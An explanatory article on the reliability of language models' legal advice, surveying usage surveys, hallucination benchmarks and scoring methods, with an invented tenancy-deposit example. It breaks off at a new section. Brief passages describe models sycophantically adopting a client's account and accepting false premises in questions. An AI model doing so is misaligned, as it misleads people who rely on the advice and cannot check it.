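# How reliable legal advice from language models is, and how its factual and relevance errors are measured

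## How language models give legal advice and how the advice goes wrong

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that reply to what a user types. Many people now ask them for legal advice, usually describing their problem in everyday words and leaving out some of the facts. The reply may misstate the law, or it may state the law correctly but be useless because that law applies in another state or to another kind of problem. Researchers who measure these errors report very different numbers, largely because they disagree about what reliable legal advice is.

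### Who asks, and about what

Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that 24% of adults in the United States have used AI to answer a legal question and another 40% would consider it. Clio, which sells software to law firms, also found that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Its earlier report, *The Science Behind Smarter Law* (2025), reported only that "more than half" of consumers had used AI for legal questions or would consider it, so the two reports do not show how fast actual use is growing.

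*Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports on a British survey of 2,000 people by the price-comparison site Uswitch. The October 2026 survey found that 39% would consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor. People who would use AI in place of a professional mentioned speed (43%), availability at any hour (42%) and cost (41%), and 29% thought the advice easy to verify. Nearly a quarter of those who had taken advice from AI, on any subject, said that some of it was wrong and had caused them a real problem.

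A survey by JUSTICE, a British legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, gives better evidence of what people actually do. It covered 3,287 people in the UK between December 2025 and January 2026, of whom 1,428 had had a legal dispute in the previous two years. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 233 of those 1,428 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. The researchers recruited through Prolific, an online panel, so the sample probably leans towards people who are comfortable with tools like chatbots. Clio's figure of 24% is higher, but it covers any legal question at any time, including questions from people who were not in a dispute.

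Seventy-seven of the chatbot users gave the researchers copies of their conversations. These were about faulty goods, tenancy deposits, evictions, dismissals, debts and family matters, mostly problems that legal aid does not cover. Some people wanted the chatbot to draft a letter or put a solicitor's email into plain language. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, and the average user drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. But chatbot users were less likely than other people to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%).

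Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sorted about 38,000 conversations in which users of its model Claude asked what they should do in their own lives into nine categories, one of which was legal matters. The high-stakes questions included immigration routes and credit card debt. Anthropic left out requests for objective information, so a question such as "how long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" would not have counted.

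### Statutes, court decisions and the law that applies

Lawyers base their answers on authority, meaning sources of law that can support a legal claim. The two main kinds are statutes and court decisions. Statutes are laws that a legislature has passed, usually in numbered sections, and court decisions are rulings in particular disputes. In England and the United States, the decisions of higher courts also bind lower courts in similar later disputes, and lawyers call such decisions precedents. Judges don't have to follow a government leaflet or a blog post, even if it explains the law well.

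Lawyers cite authorities for their statements so that readers can check them. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of citations in legal documents, uses the term "substantive citation" for one that states a legal rule and offers a case as its basis. These made up 69–70% of the citations in the study's two datasets. Others only record a case's procedural history. If the case offered in a substantive citation does not support the rule, the citation leaves the statement unsupported, even if it sounds plausible.

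An authority also has to come from the right jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or other area whose law governs the client's problem. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) describes how a chatbot might offer a Tennessee ruling to someone who faces a criminal charge in Kansas. Davies, a defence lawyer in Kansas, would then have to read the ruling, check whether Kansas follows the same rule, and compare the facts of the two cases. A client who finds the ruling on a court's website has confirmed only that it exists.

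### How a model produces an answer

A model can answer a legal question from its training alone. During training, the model predicts how a vast number of passages continue, and software adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve those predictions. Training on a statute mostly leaves the model with tendencies to produce certain wording, and seldom with a full copy of the text. The model writes its reply a fragment at a time, choosing a likely continuation at each step. It produces the section number in a citation the same way, without looking it up.

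A model should therefore do better on law that many texts repeat than on law that few texts mention, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every mention of a law or precedent in essays by several models and marked 66.9% of the mentions of precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the mentions of laws. Much of this gap probably arises because textbooks and websites often quote a country's few major codes but rarely discuss most of its many court decisions, though the study did not test this explanation. Among fields of law, answers on criminal procedure mentioned the fewest authorities and had the largest share of them marked as hallucinated, 41.4%.

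Training also ends on a certain date. If a legislature later changes a time limit, a model that answers from training alone will keep giving the old one.

The alternative is retrieval, in which the system uses the client's message to search a collection of legal texts or the web, then gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This can supply current law and exact section numbers, but each step can fail. The collection may lack the relevant provision, the search may return a neighbouring provision that uses the same words, and the model may misread a passage or ignore it and answer from its training.

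### How a consultation differs from an exam question

Models have passed legal examinations, but this does not show that they can advise a tenant, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*. Members of the public often describe their problems vaguely or incompletely, so a model has to work out what is missing. They also lack the expertise to check the answer, which makes outdated law and law from the wrong jurisdiction more dangerous to them than to a lawyer.

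In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) conclude that benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models, measure the best performance one can expect, and that a person without a lawyer will get worse results. Before anyone answers an exam question, somebody with legal training has put the facts in order, cut the irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the dispute has reached. Answering it then takes only legal reasoning, the application of rules to a well-formed question. Finding the relevant facts in a client's story is a separate skill, which Lou and Shin call lawyering.

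Research on people who represent themselves in court gives an idea of how lay people describe their legal problems. Lou and Shin cite a survey of American chief judges and court clerks, who complained of filings that left out material facts or buried them in a long chronological story. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know which group had written each draft, generally rated the lay drafts lower, with a few exceptions in each group.

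Lou and Shin also ran a small test in which they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law school exam questions. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed. The evidence is slight and the models are now old, and Lou and Shin present the test only as a starting point. It also leaves out the hardest part of a consultation, dealing with missing facts, because the questions still contained every fact needed to answer them.

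A real client may not know that a fact matters. Davies imagines a business owner who asks whether a late shipment allows her to cancel a supply contract. A chatbot points her to the right paragraph of the contract and summarises it accurately. But she had agreed by email to wait another week, which could change the advice, and she didn't think to mention it. A lawyer would have asked what she told the supplier. Lawyers and researchers use the term elicitation for asking clients questions that bring out the facts the advice depends on. The wording of a question can also mislead the model, for instance when it contains a mistaken assumption or invites sycophancy, in which the model adopts the client's account instead of testing it.

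*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) introduced *LegalHalBench*, a benchmark that takes most of its civil questions from phone calls and online enquiries to a law firm. It excludes questions shorter than 20 words and rephrases unclear ones so that a model can answer them. This makes the scoring fairer, but it removes the messages that would have forced a lawyer to ask for more information.

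### Factual errors and relevance failures

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the law or with the facts of the case. The public first learned of the problem through court filings that cited nonexistent cases, but most factual errors are less extreme. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark that classifies the errors of legal AI systems, has a category for wrong time limits. Its examples include a limitation period (the time within which a person must bring a claim) given as two years when the law allows three, and an appeal period given as ten days when the law allows fifteen. A model can also misstate the facts of the case, for example by writing that a landlord sent no list of deductions when the client never said whether the landlord had sent one.

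A relevance failure is all or part of a reply that does not bear on the client's question, facts or jurisdiction, even if it is true. The Tennessee ruling is an example, assuming that the chatbot describes it correctly and that Kansas courts follow a different rule. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a less obvious example. Someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. There is a 30-day rule for federal appeals, but the period is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reader who looks up the 30-day rule will find it and may well not check whether it applies to this case.

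Factual and relevance errors can occur separately. A wrong limitation period is relevant to the client's case, which makes it dangerous because the client has every reason to act on it. The Tennessee ruling is irrelevant, though it may contain nothing false. Both errors can also occur in one sentence. Telling the veteran "you have 30 days" draws a false conclusion from a true rule that does not apply.

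The word "hallucination" does not correspond to this distinction. It generally means invented, false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, but studies define it differently. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found hallucinations in at least 58% of answers to questions about American federal cases, and defines them as text that is "not consistent with legal facts". Under that definition, a correct account of an inapplicable ruling is not a hallucination. The annotator of the Japanese exam answers looked only at mentions of laws and precedents, and so would have missed a false statement with no citation.

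### An invented example: the deposit

JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) includes an anonymised message from a tenant who asked what to do about a landlord claiming the whole deposit. The following case resembles it, but the client, the statute and the model's reply are invented.

A client writes that the landlord kept the whole deposit over a stain after the client moved out in March, and asks for advice. The law is an imaginary Tenancy Act with three rules that matter:

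- Under section 12, a landlord must return the deposit or list the deductions within 30 days.
- Under section 22, a tenant whose landlord does neither may claim double the deposit.
- A tenant's claim expires after six months.

These rules make up the reference answer, the expert answer that a scorer compares the model's answer to. The model's reply contains five claims, where a claim is the smallest statement a reader can check on its own.

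| Claim in the model's reply | Authority cited | Comparison with the invented Act |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord had 30 days to return the deposit or list deductions | Section 12 | Right |
| A tenant can claim double if the landlord did neither | Section 21 | Right rule, wrong number: it is section 22 |
| The landlord also owes interest on the deposit | Section 40 | A real section, but about business premises |
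| The client has two years to claim | None | False: the limit is six months |
| The client should send a written demand first | None | Sensible, but not in the reference answer |

The errors differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The wrong section number is a factual error, but the client can still claim double. The false time limit could end the claim, because a client who moved out in March and believes the limit is two years may reasonably wait until winter, when it is too late to recover anything.

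The claim about interest is harder to classify. Under section 40 it is true of shops and offices, but the client rented a home, so it is false as a statement of what this landlord owes this client. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether to label it a relevance error or a factual error without either having misread the Act. Retrieval could easily produce this error, since a search for "deposit" and "landlord" would find section 40 along with the sections that apply.

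Most lawyers would probably recommend sending a written demand, which costs little. But if the reference answer doesn't mention one, a scorer who gives credit only for points in that answer will count the advice as worthless or even as an error.

The reply also leaves out three relevant questions. The first is whether the landlord listed any deductions within 30 days. If so, the right to double the deposit never arose, and the dispute is about whether a stain justifies keeping all of the money. The second is whether six months have passed. The client gave the month of the move, so only today's date is needed to work this out. The third is whether the client was a tenant or a lodger, someone who rents a room in the landlord's own home. The invented Act protects tenants, so if the client was a lodger, even the first claim, which is correct, does not apply to them. Checking the five claims one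 by one would miss all of these omissions, because none of them is a false statement.

### Four views of reliability

How bad a model's legal advice is depends on the standard used to judge it. On the view behind the work of Dahl and colleagues, advice must state real law correctly, and it errs where it departs from statutes and court decisions. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* also requires every claim to have an authority that supports it and applies to the client's case. For those who share Lou and Shin's concern for people without a lawyer, even advice that states the law well fails if nobody draws out the facts it depends on. Others would compare the model with the help people otherwise get, which may be very little for the users who, Anthropic reports, turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional.

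## The view that advice must state real law correctly

On the simplest view, legal advice is reliable only if it states real law correctly. Anyone with the text of a statute can check whether a section exists, whether it has the number the model gave, and whether the model described it accurately. Two careful people who do this should mostly agree, which one can't expect when they judge whether an answer is helpful. False law can also make an otherwise good answer harmful. In the deposit example, a reply could be clear, complete and sympathetic, but a client who believed the two-year limit and waited would still lose the claim.

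### What happens to people who rely on false law

Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* describes a man who represented himself before a British tribunal in a dispute over £12,918 in coronavirus support payments that the tax authority wanted back. He used AI to help draft his submissions, which relied on three tribunal decisions that did not exist. The tax authority noticed that the decisions were invented. He lost the appeal, but might also have lost it without the false citations.

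Bad legal advice can do harm even when it contains no invented cases. In *Mr Branden Deysel v Electra Lift Co* (2025), the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal, ruled on a man's request for more time to bring a dismissal claim. His job had ended in October 2022, and he was almost 900 days past the 21-day limit. Byrnes, in *Use of AI criticised by FWC*, thinks that ChatGPT may have led or encouraged him to bring the claim by giving poor advice on its merits. The claim had other problems, so his use of ChatGPT did not decide the outcome.

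*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public database that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations as of October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions up to March 2026 that mention fictitious cases, and in 87 of them, people representing themselves had cited those cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, found that people representing themselves also account for most of the American matters in the database.

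The database includes only errors that somebody caught in a court filing. Nobody counts the tenants who gave up a good claim because a chatbot misstated the law. The database's growth may also partly reflect more use of AI and closer checking by judges. The cases show that the harm is real, but they don't show how often models get the law wrong. To estimate that, researchers ask models legal questions and compare the answers with the law.

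### Questions about American court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* made the first systematic estimate. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues drew 5,000 cases at random from each level of the American federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where most cases start. They asked four models more than 800,000 questions. The 14 kinds of question ranged from whether a case exists and who wrote the majority opinion to whether two cases agree and what a case's central holding was, meaning the legal rule it stands for.

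For nine of the 14 kinds of question, the researchers checked replies against legal databases. The hallucination rate was the share of replies that differed from the database answer, not counting refusals as hallucinations. The databases had no answers for the other five kinds, such as questions about a case's central holding, so the researchers asked each of these questions twice, with a setting that lets replies vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two replies contradicted each other. Contradictory replies cannot both be true, but a model can also repeat the same falsehood, so this method gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

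GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time on the questions with known answers, and Meta's Llama 2 did so 88% of the time, with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 in between. The models did about as well as random guessing when asked whether two cases agreed. They made fewer errors about famous cases than obscure ones, and fewer about Supreme Court cases than district court cases. They also tended to accept false premises in questions. When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision that it had never overruled, they often gave a year. Llama 2 rarely made this mistake, but it also tended to deny that real cases existed.

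Dahl and colleagues conclude that the risks are highest for people without lawyers, who mostly appear in lower courts and are more likely to ask a question that rests on a mistake. That seems right, but the 58% doesn't measure how often a consultation contains false law. It comes from questions about randomly chosen federal cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion, which a tenant wouldn't ask. Deposits, divorces and most debts come under state law in the United States, often under a statute. A model giving advice can also select which authorities to cite, and may select well-known ones, whereas the researchers sampled evenly across the years and so included many obscure cases. The four models they tested are also several generations old.

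### LegalHalBench and its three scores

LegalHalBench, the benchmark from *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, comes closer to a consultation. It has 1,988 questions on Chinese law. The 1,384 civil questions, mostly from a law firm's enquiries, concern matters such as inheritance, marriage, loans and traffic accidents. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference answers to these, and lawyers corrected the drafts and supplied the statutes. The other 604 questions, almost a third of the benchmark, are criminal and are not consultations. The researchers extracted them from court judgments, with the facts as the prosecution had set them out.

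The benchmark distinguishes five types of hallucination:

- **Wrong name:** the answer calls the Clean Air Act the "Air Protection Act".
- **Wrong number:** the answer cites section 302 instead of section 303.
- **Invented provision:** the answer cites an article on data privacy in a law that has no such article.
- **Irrelevant provision:** the answer cites a real rule on road safety in reply to a question about inheritance.
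- **Unlawful suggestion:** the answer recommends something that the law prohibits.

The road safety rule is a relevance failure, which the definition in *Large Legal Fictions* does not cover. More recent schemes also differ in how they treat such failures. *LexAgentHallu* has separate categories for invented sources, such as Article 1300 of a Civil Code that has only 1,260 articles, and for citations with the right article but the wrong paragraph. But it groups real sources that do not apply with real sources that the model misdescribes, so a count of that category mixes relevance failures with factual errors.

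LegalHalBench's main score is the non-hallucinated statute rate (NHSR), the share of statutes in the model's answers that are correct in every respect:

NHSR = (1/N) × Σ (nameᵢ × numberᵢ × contentᵢ)

N is the number of statutes in the answers. For each statute, the name, number and content each score 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the formula multiplies the three scores. A single mistake therefore reduces the product to 0, so a section with the right name and content but a number that is off by one scores the same as an invented section.

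The statute relevance score runs from 0 to 10. If a statute contains no hallucinations, a language model rates how well the statute answers the client's question, giving 10 if it answers directly and 5 if it gives some help. If the statute contains a hallucination, the model instead compares the statute's content with that of a reference statute.

The claim truthfulness score measures how well the reference statute supports the advice in an answer. GPT-4-turbo rates the advice from 0 to 5, and the researchers double the result. The final score is 0 if the statute prohibits the advice, 2 if it partly contradicts the advice, 6 if it neither supports nor contradicts it, 8 if it supports it indirectly, and 10 if it supports it directly.

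| Model | Fully correct statutes (NHSR) | Statute relevance (0–10) | Claim truthfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.0% | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| LexiLaw, a Chinese legal model | 17.6% | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| GLM4 9B before extra training | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM4 9B after extra training | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |

The researchers trained GLM4, a small Chinese model, further in two stages, first on about 16,000 legal questions whose answers cite real provisions. The second stage, called Hard Sample-aware Iterative Direct Preference Optimization (HIPO), had three rounds. In each round, the model answered training questions again, and the researchers dropped those it now answered well and trained it to prefer the correct answers to its own on the rest. The share of fully correct statutes rose almost sixfold, to the best result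 in the study, though more than 60% of the model's statutes still failed the statute test. Truthfulness rose much less. The researchers used the same test to pick the questions for each round, and they wanted the model to recite provisions word for word, so part of the gain probably comes from better recitation. They also gave several models retrieved statutes, which made little difference to how closely the answers resembled the reference answers.

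Three lawyers checked the automatic scores on samples of 100 answers. Their majority verdict on whether a statute was hallucinated matched the automatic one 98% of the time. For the other two scores, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scorers put the answers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 for relevance but only 0.62 for truthfulness. The 98% agreement is slightly less impressive given that most statutes fail. The average pass rate across the 16 models and variants is about 19%, so in a sample with that mix, a scorer who failed every statute without reading it would still be right about 81% of the time.

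### Scoring the deposit reply

The table applies LegalHalBench's rules to the five claims in the invented reply about the deposit. It assumes that the reply describes each section it cites, that the reference statutes are section 12, section 22 and the six-month limit, and that the scorer rates all five claims separately.

| Claim in the reply | Statute test | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days to return the deposit (section 12) | Pass | 10 |
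| Double the deposit (section 21, should be 22) | Fail: wrong number | 10 |
| Interest on the deposit (section 40) | Fail: the reply omits that it covers only business premises | 6 |
| Two years to claim (no citation) | Not counted | 0 |
| Send a written demand first (no citation) | Not counted | 6 |
| **Result** | **1 of 3** | **6.4 on average** |

One of the three citations passes, so the NHSR is 33%. By far the most harmful error is giving a false time limit instead of the correct six months, but this doesn't affect the NHSR because the reply cites no statute for the limit. The wrong section number lowers the NHSR even though it is nearly harmless. The truthfulness score does count the false limit, but averages it with harmless claims.

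### Why GPT-4o gets 16% for statutes and 9.3 for truthfulness

GPT-4o gets about five in six statutes wrong, but its advice scores 9.3 out of 10 for truthfulness, and these results seem to conflict. The paper describes the statute test in two ways. The body defines a correct statute by comparison with "the golden reference statute", which suggests that a model fails if it relies on a different but equally good statute. That could explain the conflict. Under the procedure in the appendix, however, a correct statute can pass even if the reference answer doesn't mention it. Software searches a database of real statutes for the one most similar in content to the provision the model described, then checks the model's name, number and content against it. The road safety rule in the answer about inheritance can also pass, because the test doesn't measure relevance. The test could still fail a correct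 citation if two laws contain nearly the same wording and the search returns the wrong one.

The requirements on wording explain more of the gap. The comparison requires the model's text to contain the text of the real provision. Taken literally, this means that even an accurate excerpt would fail, because the model must reproduce the entire provision. The researchers may have meant that the provision must contain the model's text, but a good paraphrase can fail either way. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that this matters a great deal. Fewer than 1% of its statutes passed, so its relevance score of 6.4 comes almost entirely from statutes that failed. For those, the score measures agreement with the content of a reference statute, so on average the failed statutes had a good deal of their legal content right. The study doesn't break the failures down into wrong names, wrong numbers and wrong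 content, so it doesn't show how many were harmless.

The lawyers' check, however, suggests that the statute test did not fail many statutes that lawyers consider sound, since their verdicts matched it 98% of the time. A plausible explanation is that the lawyers were also strict, and called a statute hallucinated if its number was wrong even when the rule was right. This standard suits someone who has to cite the section in a letter to a landlord, but it is too strict for someone who only wants to know whether to write the letter.

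The language model that extracts statutes is also instructed to skip any that the answer names without describing. If an answer says only "see section 40", the statute test therefore does not check that citation, even if the section does not exist.

The truthfulness score is lenient. A suggestion that the reference statute neither supports nor contradicts gets 6 out of 10, whether it is good advice based on another statute or a false claim on a point the reference statute does not cover. None of the 16 models and variants scored below 8.3. GPT-4o's average of 9.3 could mean that 82.5% of its suggestions had direct support and the rest were neutral, or that 93% had direct support and 7% recommended something the law prohibits. Given this ambiguity and the score's weaker correlation with the lawyers' ratings, the average is poor evidence that GPT-4o's advice was sound.

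### The same legal problem in three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) had lawyers look up the law that a model cited and compare it with the model's summary. They rewrote 100 Reddit posts by people seeking legal advice as scenarios of a sentence or two, each followed by a question. The scenarios were split equally among housing, employment, family matters, and crime or traffic. The researchers removed anything that tied a post to one place, then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about each scenario as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, give the exact provision that supported the answer, and summarise it. The researchers ran each question ten times and evaluated the most frequent response, which gave 900 responses.

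Two lawyers on the team divided the responses between them and used four labels:

- **Accurate:** the summary is right in all essential respects.
- **Minor hallucination:** the summary is right in most essential respects, or the reference is slightly off.
- **Major hallucination:** the summary is worse than that.
- **No law:** the model replied that no written law applied.

Both lawyers labelled 216 of the responses so that the team could measure their agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.66 on the 201 responses that cited a law. Researchers usually consider this substantial agreement, but the two practising lawyers still disagreed about whether some summaries of statutes were accurate, even with written guidelines.

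| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Housing questions had the highest hallucination rate, at 65%, followed by crime and traffic (55%), family (51%) and employment (44%). The rate was highest for housing questions about Sydney, where 79% of responses contained a hallucination, and most of these were major. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and never got it fully right. Their hallucination rate for the Fair Work Act, which covers employment throughout Australia, was 39%. Curran and colleagues suspect that the laws of smaller jurisdictions appear less often in the training data, but they had no access to that data.

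Wholly invented laws were rare, appearing in 0.5% of responses. In nearly all the hallucinations, a model cited a nonexistent part of a real law or summarized a real provision incorrectly. In one minor case, a model correctly answered that a landlord in California has 21 days to return a deposit, but cited subsection (g)(1) of the right section instead of (h)(1). That error would not harm a tenant who acted on the answer.

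A response with a major hallucination may still give sensible advice. One response about Sydney stated that a court can issue an arrest warrant for a defendant who flees before trial, but cited a provision on appeals against the loss of parole. The lawyers labelled the summary of the law, not the answer. They also checked that each answer addressed the question and that the summary supported it, and confirmed this for all but 22 of the 900 responses. But a false summary can support a true answer, so the overall hallucination rate of 54% does not mean that 54% of people would have received wrong advice.

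The treatment of the "no law" label also affects the ranking of the models. Responses with this label count towards the total but never as hallucinations, so a model lowers its hallucination rate by replying that no law applies. Gemini did this 75 times out of 300, compared with 10 times for GPT-4o and once for Claude. Its overall rate of 53% is close to those of the other two (52% and 56%). When only responses that cite a law are counted, Gemini's rate rises to 71%, while GPT-4o's and Claude's hardly change.

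Across the ten repetitions, the more often a model gave exactly the same response, the less likely that response was to contain a hallucination. A client could ask a chatbot the same question several times and treat a change in the cited section as a warning, though this wouldn't catch an error that the model makes every time.

### Citations in exam essays

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* reports hallucination rates of 66.9% for precedents and 14.8% for laws, based on 441 mentions of precedents and 2,575 of laws. A law school graduate, working alone, counted a bare name or number as hallucinated if it did not match a real law or precedent, and a quotation if it contradicted its source. LegalHalBench, by contrast, leaves out bare citations. The study tests exam answers rather than consultations. The models received detailed facts and an instruction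 to apply the law in force on the exam date, and they wrote for an examiner who expects them to cite authorities.

Law professors also graded the essays, so hallucination rates can be compared with quality. When the models received only the question, 34.7% of the authorities in the essays by OpenAI's o3 were hallucinated, against 11.7% for GPT-4o. Yet o3's essays averaged 29.8 out of 100, a poor mark but well above GPT-4o's 16.2. One reason may be that GPT-4o mentioned only 103 authorities in 21 essays, while o3 mentioned 681, of which 445 were correct. A low hallucination rate can therefore result from citing very little.

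This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank models by the share of their citations that are false. A client may still be worse off with o3's essays. An examiner recognises the 236 false authorities and gives credit for the rest, but a client cannot tell which ones are false.

### Real citations in newer models

Since then the best models have almost stopped inventing statutes, at least for Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and checked every section they cited against the Thai statute book. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answering from memory, cited 6,157 sections and invented none of them. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The worst model, a small one that anyone can download and run, invented 53% of the sections it cited.

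Models have improved less steadily at citing court decisions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive models used in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a case citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its reference. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. No comparable figures exist for the models of late 2026, so the Thai results may not carry over to American case law.

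A model can cite a section that exists but is the wrong one for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using a score that is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they have nothing in common. When answering from memory, the large companies' models that are available only through their developers' services scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because a lawyer may cite a related section that the court did not need. But a test that checks only whether a section exists would give Claude Fable 5.1 a perfect score, even though the model is still some way from citing the sections a court would.

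Checking what an authority says is also much harder than checking whether it exists, which weakens the claim that factual errors are easy to verify. *Is this Citation on Point?* found that leading models accepted 40–63% of citations to authorities that discuss the right topic but make a different point. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real court briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84% of all the errors, but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its combined score for missed errors and false alarms was 55%, which implies that about six in ten of the errors it flagged were false alarms. Checking is harder still for people without lawyers, because they have no access to the commercial databases that lawyers use to check a case.

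Checking the content also requires the right version of the law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that just over half cite law that has since changed. They then gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) either the version in force at the time of the decision or the current one. When an amendment had changed the rule, answers based on the current version scored an average of 0.45 points out of 10 lower than those based on the earlier version. When an amendment had changed only the wording, scores did not drop. This is another reason to doubt that a statute test should require exact wording.

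One of their cases concerns a woman who died without a spouse, children or parents, and whose sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Thailand rejected the claim because the section in force did not include siblings among the heirs. The legislature added them the following year. An answer that correctly gave that section's name, number and current content would have wrongly implied that the sister was entitled to the money.

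## The view that every claim needs an authority that applies to the case

In the Thai case about the lump sum, an answer could quote the current section accurately and still mislead the sister, because an earlier version governed her claim. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Maksym Taranukhin and Vered Shwartz argue that the definition of hallucination should include such errors. They define hallucination as making a legal claim that matters to the user without legal warrant, meaning without an authority that supports the claim in that user's situation.

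The source has to exist, support the claim, apply in the user's legal context, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal status that the model gives it. Taranukhin and Shwartz write this as a relation W(c, a, k) between a claim c, an authority a and a context k. The context includes the jurisdiction, the forum (the court or tribunal), the date, the procedural stage and the type of user. A change in context alone can change whether the authority warrants the claim. For example, the federal rule on 30-day appeals warrants "you have 30 days" for someone who has lost to a private company, but not for someone who has lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

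### A real source and a supporting source

Many published hallucination rates cover only the first of these conditions. Liu and colleagues call their rates for ChatGPT models a lower bound, since a model can also cite a real case for something the case doesn't say. In their example, a lawyer in a Pennsylvania defamation suit cited a real appeal decision to support a point about what a plaintiff must prove about the defamatory words, but the decision doesn't discuss that point.

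Liu and colleagues also checked 300 answers from the *Large Legal Fictions* data in which models had stated a case's central holding, and found that only 42 were right. Checking that the cited cases exist would have caught none of these errors. The models are old and were given little more than a citation and a year, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current chatbots.

### What the argument takes from Toulmin and Schauer

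The word "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In an example from his *The Uses of Argument*, someone claims that Harry is a British subject and offers as evidence that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects, which connects the evidence to the claim. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains the rest of the scheme. The nationality statutes are the backing, which shows why the rule holds. A rebuttal is a circumstance that would set the rule aside, such as Harry's parents being aliens. Because rebuttals are possible, the claim also needs a qualifier such as "presumably".

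The veteran's appeal fits this scheme well. The evidence is that the veteran lost a federal civil case, the warrant is that anyone who loses such a case has 30 days to appeal, and the backing is the text of the federal rule. The rebuttal is that a federal agency was a party. Checking the citation confirms the backing but leaves the rebuttal unexamined. Taranukhin and Shwartz use "warrant" slightly differently from Toulmin, to mean the relation between a claim and its source rather than the general rule, but they keep the idea that a particular fact can defeat an otherwise good argument.

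Their concern with the status of sources draws on the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. They cite his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), which has a chapter with the same title as his earlier essay, *Authority and Authorities* (2008). In the essay, Schauer explains that an authority gives people a reason to follow it because of where it comes from, whether or not they find its content convincing. A lower court in New York must follow a ruling of the state's highest court even if the judge thinks the ruling is a mistake. Schauer prefers to call authorities mandatory or optional. For example, a federal trial judge in the Southern District of New York must follow the Supreme Court and the regional appeals court, but may ignore the trial court in the neighbouring district. Schauer thinks the usual term "persuasive authority" is close to a contradiction, because a judge who is persuaded by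 an argument doesn't need its author's authority.

A chatbot can summarise a ruling accurately and still mislead the client by presenting it as binding when the court doesn't have to follow it. This matters most once a dispute reaches a judge. A tenant who only wants to know whether to write to the landlord may do just as well with an accurate government leaflet, even though it isn't legally binding.

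### Which claims need a source

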